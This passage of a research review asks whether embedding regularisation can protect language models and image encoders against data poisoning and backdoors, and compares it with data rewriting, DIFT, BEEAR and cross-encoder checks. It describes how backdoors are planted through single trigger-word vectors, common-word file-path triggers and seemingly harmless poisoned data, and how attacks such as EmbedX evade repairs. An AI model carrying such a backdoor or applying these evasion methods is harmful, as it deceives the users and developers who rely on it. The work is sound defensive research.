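In tests on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, both remedies kept training stable at high rates where the unmodified models failed.

None of this work used poisoned data, and the cone it addresses is not a sign of poisoning, because it also forms on clean text. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the shift to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to update a model's parameters. The benefits for ordinary performance are also uncertain. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes the findings on such regularisers as mixed, with improvements in some studies and no effect or a loss in others.

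### Why a penalty on the token table could miss a backdoor

Centring cannot act as a defence if the model keeps separate embedding tables for reading and predicting. Subtracting the same vector from every output vector changes all the scores by the same amount, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, and so do scores of 2, 0 and −2. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that the loss and its gradients also stay the same. Apart from rounding errors, a model trained on poisoned text would therefore make the same predictions with or without centring, including after the trigger.

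The penalty version is no better in principle. Any backdoored model could shift its output vectors until μ is zero without changing its predictions, so the penalty does not favour a clean model over a backdoored one.

The cosine penalty affects what a model learns, but it only weakly constrains any single token. This matters because an attack can work by changing just one vector. The attack in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* changes the trigger word's vector in a finished BERT text classifier, which then gives the attacker's label to any sentence containing that word. The vector keeps its original length, so a penalty or check on vector lengths would not detect the change. The output for sentences without the word is also unchanged, so tests on clean text would miss it too.

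The edit would barely change a cosine penalty. When only one vector changes, the penalty depends solely on the angle between that vector and the sum of all the others. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so an enormous number of directions share any given angle and therefore have the same penalty. Even the largest possible change of direction would alter the penalty by no more than 0.00008 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The attack shows that one well-placed vector is enough for a backdoor, and that an average over the whole embedding table is a poor way to detect it. However, the attack tampers with a model after training, so it doesn't prove that poisoned text would produce such a vector during pre-training.

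Laplacian regularisation might do slightly better, since it penalises any token, including a trigger, whose vector moves far from those of tokens that occur in similar contexts. However, it measures similarity with the model's own hidden states, which the poisoned data also influences during training, and the attacker chooses the contexts in which the trigger appears.

Yu and colleagues come closest to addressing rare triggers because their method targets rare tokens. But they designed it to preserve the updates that pull a token's vector towards contexts where the token actually occurs, including contexts in poisoned documents.

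#### Backdoors outside the table

A backdoor can work without changing the token table. If the trigger is a file path made of common words, each word also appears in huge amounts of clean text, which keeps its vector roughly in its normal position. The model can recognise the combination only in its later layers, which combine information from different tokens. Hu and colleagues had far more success with this kind of trigger than with a rare string. After fine-tuning, their backdoor's success rate was 92.0% on paths that were not in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that were. The model had evidently learned a general pattern, so the backdoor is even less likely to have depended on a few unusual rows of the table.

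Freezing the embedding table wouldn't necessarily help, even for a rare trigger. A token with a fixed, random vector is still distinguishable from every other token, so the later layers could learn to respond to it.

A developer could penalise the later layers directly. *GeoLAN* (2026), which aims to make the directions inside a language model easier to explain, includes such a penalty. The penalty scales the vectors at a chosen layer to length 1 and compares their variance in random directions with 1/*d*, the value for an isotropic arrangement in *d* dimensions. It resembles SIGReg but checks only the variance, not the whole shape of the distribution. *GeoLAN* also proves that a low penalty limits the share of vectors in any narrow cone if the vectors average to zero.

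The limit is too loose to rule out a poisoned document. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions achieves a remarkably good result, with the variance in a typical direction within 1% of the ideal. The proof then guarantees only that no very narrow cone contains more than about 0.7% of the vectors. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned document has 1,680 tokens on average, or 0.08% of a batch of two million. All their vectors could point the same way without breaking the limit. The penalty might still discourage such a cluster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

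#### What counts as a mismatch in text?

RoCLIP can replace a suspicious caption because a photograph of a cat has a limited range of sensible captions. The text used to train a language model is not paired with images or anything else it could be checked against in this way.

The next-token loss has the same form as InfoNCE, with the hidden state as the anchor, the true next token as the positive and the rest of the vocabulary as negatives. Researchers can also add further contrasts. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) trains a language model to produce token representations that are isotropic and easy to tell apart, and reports less degenerate text. A language model therefore has plenty of vectors to push apart, but it lacks a signal that a particular continuation is wrong, because ordinary text often continues in unexpected ways. Replacing each surprising token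 with the most predictable one would remove much of what the model is supposed to learn.

Language models also have to let short strings change how they handle everything that follows. A request to answer in German should change the language of the reply, whatever the subject. The German-switching backdoor uses the same ability with a different trigger. A small patch that outweighs the rest of the picture is at least suspicious in an image encoder, and a penalty might discourage it. But a penalty that prevented a few words from outweighing the rest of the text would also make a language model worse at following instructions.

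### Evidence from search models

The closest thing to a controlled test concerns a different threat. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), who are unrelated to the team behind CTRL, studied models that turn search queries and documents into embeddings and match them by similarity. They measured how much search results worsened when queries were misspelled, reordered or reworded. They also planted misleading passages among the documents being searched, which researchers call corpus poisoning even though it doesn't change the training data.

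Models whose document embeddings were crowded together were more fragile. On MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, the average cosine similarity between a model's document embeddings correlated with the damage from misspellings (0.91), synonyms (0.97) and planted passages (0.91). However, these figures come from only seven models, which differed in much more than their geometry.

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the crowding was the cause. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model with a cosine penalty on its document embeddings. On a set of financial questions, this reduced the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.14 and left search quality unchanged, but it did not consistently make the model more robust to altered queries. They concluded that crowding is more useful as a warning sign than as something to train against.

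The experiment fine-tuned models on clean data and tested them only on altered queries. It did not involve pre-training or poisoned data, so it provides little direct evidence about backdoors. But it does give good reason to doubt that spreading out a model's embeddings will make it robust just because fragile models have crowded embeddings. The case for embedding regularisation in language models currently relies on a very similar inference.

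### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared language models pre-trained on poisoned text with and without an embedding regulariser. The experiment is feasible, because Souly and colleagues have shown that an attack works reliably on a model with only 600 million parameters.

A researcher could train that model with 0, 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and four regulariser weights, including zero. Three random seeds for each combination would make 48 training runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiment, many of them much larger. The poisoned documents and their positions in the training data would have to be the same at every weight.

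The most informative result would be the number of documents the attack needs, since the success rate at a single document count could miss a partial effect. An attack with 500 documents might succeed every time at every weight, even if the regulariser had raised the minimum from between 100 and 250 documents to between 250 and 500. Such a shift would be evidence of protection, though it might not be very valuable if an attacker can cheaply publish another 250 web pages. The models trained without poison would show how much each weight reduces ordinary performance, and whether the regulariser itself makes the model behave oddly after the trigger phrase.

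The regularisers should include at least one on the token table and one on a later layer. Centring would be a useful control in a model with separate input and output tables, because it can change the predictions only through rounding. Any protection it appeared to give would therefore show how much the results vary by chance.

The researcher knows the trigger, so they could also do a few extra runs with the trigger tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values. If the backdoor formed just as easily, it would not depend on changes to those vectors, and there would be little point in looking for a better penalty on the embedding table.

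Researchers can measure a gibberish backdoor straight after pre-training. For a backdoor that affects an agent's actions, they would have to continue the comparison through fine-tuning, where the attack by Hu and colleagues first became visible. The comparison should also include a trigger made of common words, because an attacker who knew that the developer was regularising the vectors of rare tokens would have no reason to use a rare one.

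## How does regularisation compare with removing the poison or repairing the model?

Removing the poison or repairing the model has much better experimental support than embedding regularisation. But each alternative depends on something the developer may not have, such as trusted examples, a list of bad behaviours or a clean second model. Regularisation only requires the developer to choose a penalty and its weight, though it is hard to tell whether the choice was right without a known attack to test against.

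| Defence | What the defender needs | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or rewrite the data | A way to recognise poison, or trusted text to imitate | Processing every example | The poison looks harmless |
| Regularise the embeddings | A penalty that corruption raises | Clean accuracy, and a new training run for each setting | The poisoned arrangement has a low penalty |
| Find the poison during training | Poison that stands out, and perhaps some trusted examples | Repeated searches of the training set | The poison is too rare or too spread out |
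| Repair the finished model | Examples of the behaviour to remove | A short extra training stage | The backdoor does something else, or barely moves the embeddings |
| Check inputs at use | Trusted models for comparison | Extra computation for every input | The trusted models are corrupted too |

### Cleaning the data before training

Rewriting training data can remove a trigger without detecting it first, which filtering cannot do. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) introduced open-book benign rewriting for language model fine-tuning data. The method retrieves examples similar to each training example from a trusted collection and shows them to a language model, which then rewrites the training example in a safe form.

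They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor. The table gives average attack success rates, and the total time for training and testing the largest model under one of the attacks:

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Open-book rewriting | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
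| Rewriting without trusted examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | At use | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

CROW is a regulariser, so this experiment comes closest to directly comparing rewriting with regularisation, and regularisation did far worse. On one of the four models, attacks succeeded more often with CROW (76.1%) than without it (68.7%). But CROW encourages consistency between consecutive layers of the model and does not control how the embeddings of different inputs spread out. The experiment also involved only fine-tuning.

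Almost a third of the attacks still worked after rewriting. When 2% of the fine-tuning data was malicious but contained no triggers, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with rose from 2% to 72%, and rewriting reduced it only to 33%. Halloran and Bhatt prove that trusted examples make a benign rewrite more likely, but not by how much. On ordinary benchmarks, models trained on rewritten data did about as well as the others or slightly better.

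#### Poison that looks harmless

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning data that gives a model a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion, although the individual examples look innocent. The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the data. A language model told exactly how the attack worked flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing every answer more than halved the attack's success for three of the four targets but did not stop it. Success rose for the fourth target.

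Four of the defences looked for unusual examples in an embedding space, and they also failed. By default, every example in the datasets was poisoned, so methods that look for an unusual minority had little to find. The embeddings also came from a general-purpose sentence encoder, not from the model being trained. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a fixed number of documents. Someone who controls only a small part of a web crawl would therefore find this attack much harder to use.

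If poison can look harmless to a judge that knows the attack, a defender has to examine what the data do to the model. This strengthens the case for acting during or after training, but not for any particular penalty. Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting models' internals and auditing models after training, but they did not test a regulariser. A model's liking for a country may not produce a tight cluster or reduce the variance of the embeddings, so the penalties described earlier might not respond to it.

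Audits that asked models direct questions raised suspicion about every model with the ordinary version of the attack, but also about 30% of clean ones. They worked much less well when the liking appeared only after a trigger.

### Finding poison while the encoder trains

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, combine detection with something very like a spreading penalty. Their method, density-based identification and fine-tuning, protects contrastive image encoders by making use of the tight clusters that triggered images tend to form:

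1. During training, it measures the distance from each image's embedding to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A short distance means a dense neighbourhood, and the images in the densest ones become suspects.
2. It compares the suspects with ten trusted images from each class. A harmless image should be close to the trusted images of some class, so DIFT clears those suspects and keeps the ones far from every class.
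3. It repeats the search as training continues until the set of suspects settles down, then adds other images with similar embeddings.
4. It fine-tunes the encoder on the suspects alone, to push them apart.
5. It removes the suspects from the dataset and finishes training on the rest.

For *n* suspects with embeddings *x*<sub>i</sub>, the loss in the fourth step is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

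The first term rewards distance between suspects, and the second stops the embeddings from growing without limit. The small constant ε only keeps the calculation stable.

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT mainly against CTRL, with 1% of the images poisoned. They compared it with an older defence that looks for dense clusters after training, removes them and trains a new encoder:

| Dataset | Method | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, filter and retrain | Attack success, DIFT | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, DIFT |
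|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 2.5% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 1.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |
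| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 3.6% | 49.0% | 44.6% |

The loss of three to four points on ImageNet-100 is the largest cost, although filtering and retraining lost about as much.

Removing the poison alone did not stop the attack. When Zhu and colleagues skipped DIFT's fourth step, which pushes poisoned embeddings apart, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR because the encoder had already learned the backdoor. This is some of the best evidence that pushing poisoned embeddings apart can weaken a backdoor. It does not show that a penalty that spreads out all embeddings would do the same, since DIFT applies its loss only to images it has already flagged.

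DIFT's second step may work poorly if poisoned and target-class images are as entangled as Li and colleagues measured. If the two groups overlap completely, the poisoned images should also be close to that class's trusted examples. The step would also be harder to apply to web data, which have no fixed list of classes from which to choose trusted examples, and in which harmless duplicates could be both dense and unlike any of those examples.

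Very small amounts of poison could also escape. If *k* is 10, three poisoned images cannot make each other's neighbourhoods look dense, and three were enough for the targeted attack by Carlini and Terzis. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that embeddings move closer together as a backdoor gets stronger, but it says almost nothing about rare poison. The part of their bound that depends on the backdoor is proportional to:

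$$1-\gamma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

Here γ is the poisoned share of the data and *C* is the strength of the backdoor. With γ at 1%, even an infinitely strong backdoor lowers this quantity by only 0.01%. The clusters do appear in the experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that another attack will produce them.

### Repairing a finished language model

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, repair language models without looking for the trigger. They noticed that quite different triggers shift a model's internal embeddings in a roughly uniform direction. BEEAR therefore searches for a shift δ that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The two steps alternate:

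$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\right]$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j L\big(F_\theta(p_j),\,q_j\big)$$

*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, δ) is the model's output for a harmful request *x* when δ is added at a middle layer. In most tests, the bad answer was the word "Sure" and the good answer was a refusal. The last term preserves normal answers *q* to ordinary prompts *p*.

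BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 82–99% to below 10% on seven models with backdoors that unlock harmful answers. An eighth model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks when the trigger was present, and in none after the repair. But for that model the defenders took their examples of bad behaviour from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender would not have. Helpfulness scores rose slightly throughout, but the backdoors had damaged some of the models, which left room for improvement.

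To use BEEAR, the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may not work well if the defender trains against harmful answers in general but the backdoor inserts a particular web address. They leave the study of attacks designed to evade BEEAR for future work.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *EmbedX*. Their attack constrains a backdoored model so that its internal embeddings look much the same with and without the trigger, which leaves BEEAR less of a shift to find. BEEAR reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 82%. Without the constraints, BEEAR reduced the rate to 44.5%, so hiding the shift accounts for a good part of the attack's resistance. But 44.5% is far above the rates in BEEAR's original tests. Part of the reason may be a mismatch between the attack's goal and the defender's examples, as EmbedX's sample outputs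 include a malicious link.

The attacker in EmbedX controls the model's training and edits its token embeddings directly. Someone who can only plant web pages has much less control over internal embeddings, so EmbedX does not show that ordinary data poisoning can evade BEEAR equally well. It does show that a backdoor can work without a large, obvious shift, which is a problem for any defence that relies on one, including a regulariser.

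### Checking embeddings at use

A user who can't inspect or retrain an encoder can still compare its output with other encoders' output. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to arrange images in similar ways. If the encoder places a panda photo among Rottweilers and two trusted encoders do not, the user has a reason to distrust it.

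The defence trains a small network on clean images to convert all the embeddings into comparable vectors. It then computes an energy *E*, which is low when the encoders agree:

$$-E = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

Here *h*<sub>s</sub> comes from the suspect encoder, *h*<sub>k</sub> comes from the *k*-th trusted encoder, and α and β are learned numbers. A second version of the network also replaces a suspicious embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders.

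This cleaning reduced the average attack success of seven backdoors in an image encoder trained on ImageNet from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 66.5% on triggered images and slightly, to 77.5%, on clean images. In two attacks on CLIP models, no triggered image was classified as the target class after cleaning.

The results depend heavily on the trusted encoders. In a test with four of them, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could also fool some of the encoders. Fooling one usually did no harm, but fooling SigLIP2 alone raised attack success to 26%. Fooling SigLIP2 and one other encoder raised it to between 46% and 78%, and fooling all four raised it to 100%. Developers often train encoders on overlapping web data, so one set of poisoned pages could conceivably corrupt several of them.

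Someone with two good, trusted encoders needs a reason to keep using a suspect one, and the best reason is probably that they have already built other software around it. The defence has so far been limited to images, and Chen and colleagues leave language and audio to future work.

### Comparing the costs

A regulariser needs very little extra computation. Comparing every pair in a batch of 8,192 embeddings with 128 dimensions takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, about as many as a ResNet-50 needs to process two photographs. Choosing the penalty's weight takes far more computation, because each setting needs its own pre-training run. A developer who discovers a problem after pre-training can no longer add the penalty to that run.

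Repairs are much quicker to revise. If one fails, the defender can try again with different examples. BEEAR took about six minutes on a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 10 to 23 hours for a method that searched for possible trigger text on the same hardware.

Rewriting added less than two minutes in the experiment by Halloran and Bhatt, but pre-training involves far more text. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. A rewriter as large as the new model would have to read and write every document, which would increase the training computation by about two-thirds. A rewriter a tenth of that size would add about 7%. Both figures leave out the retrieved examples, which the rewriter also has to read. The developer would also need trusted text on every subject in the crawl.

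Checks that run whenever the model is used require more total computation as usage grows. CleanGen increased the time to generate the test answers from 0.3 minutes to 29.3, almost a hundredfold. The Platonic Defense has to run its trusted encoders on every image, and even a faster version of its cleaning step ran the repair network 36 times per image.

### Can regularisation and detection work together?

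Since these defences fail in different ways, a developer might want to combine several. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks in another phase. Their survey doesn't cover poisoned pre-training data, but the same argument probably applies there.

However, spreading embeddings could interfere with detection. In the earlier uniformity example, the similarity was 0.9 between poisoned images and 0.5 between harmless images of the same class. These similarities correspond to distances of 0.45 and 1.0, so the poisoned images are more than twice as dense by DIFT's measure. If a spreading penalty lowers their similarity to 0.6 without affecting the harmless images, the distance between them grows to 0.89 and they are only 12% denser. They might all still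 lie in the target class's region, in which case the backdoor would work as before but the detector would probably miss it.

None of these studies measured whether this happens. DIFT's results offer some indirect reassurance, because SimCLR already pushes embeddings apart and DIFT still reduced attack success on it to between 0.7% and 5.3%. A stronger penalty might give different results.

Regularisation can also help detection. In SafeCLIP, for instance, the within-modality loss seems to keep the division between safe and risky pairs accurate. The order of detection and regularisation may matter most. DIFT first finds the dense cluster and then breaks it up, whereas a penalty applied from the first epoch might disperse the cluster before anyone has looked for it.

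Researchers could test this by running DIFT's search on encoders trained with the same poison but different uniformity weights. They would need to record the share of poisoned images the search finds and the attack success rate before any repair. The regulariser would be protecting the poison from detection if a higher weight lowered the share found without lowering the success rate.
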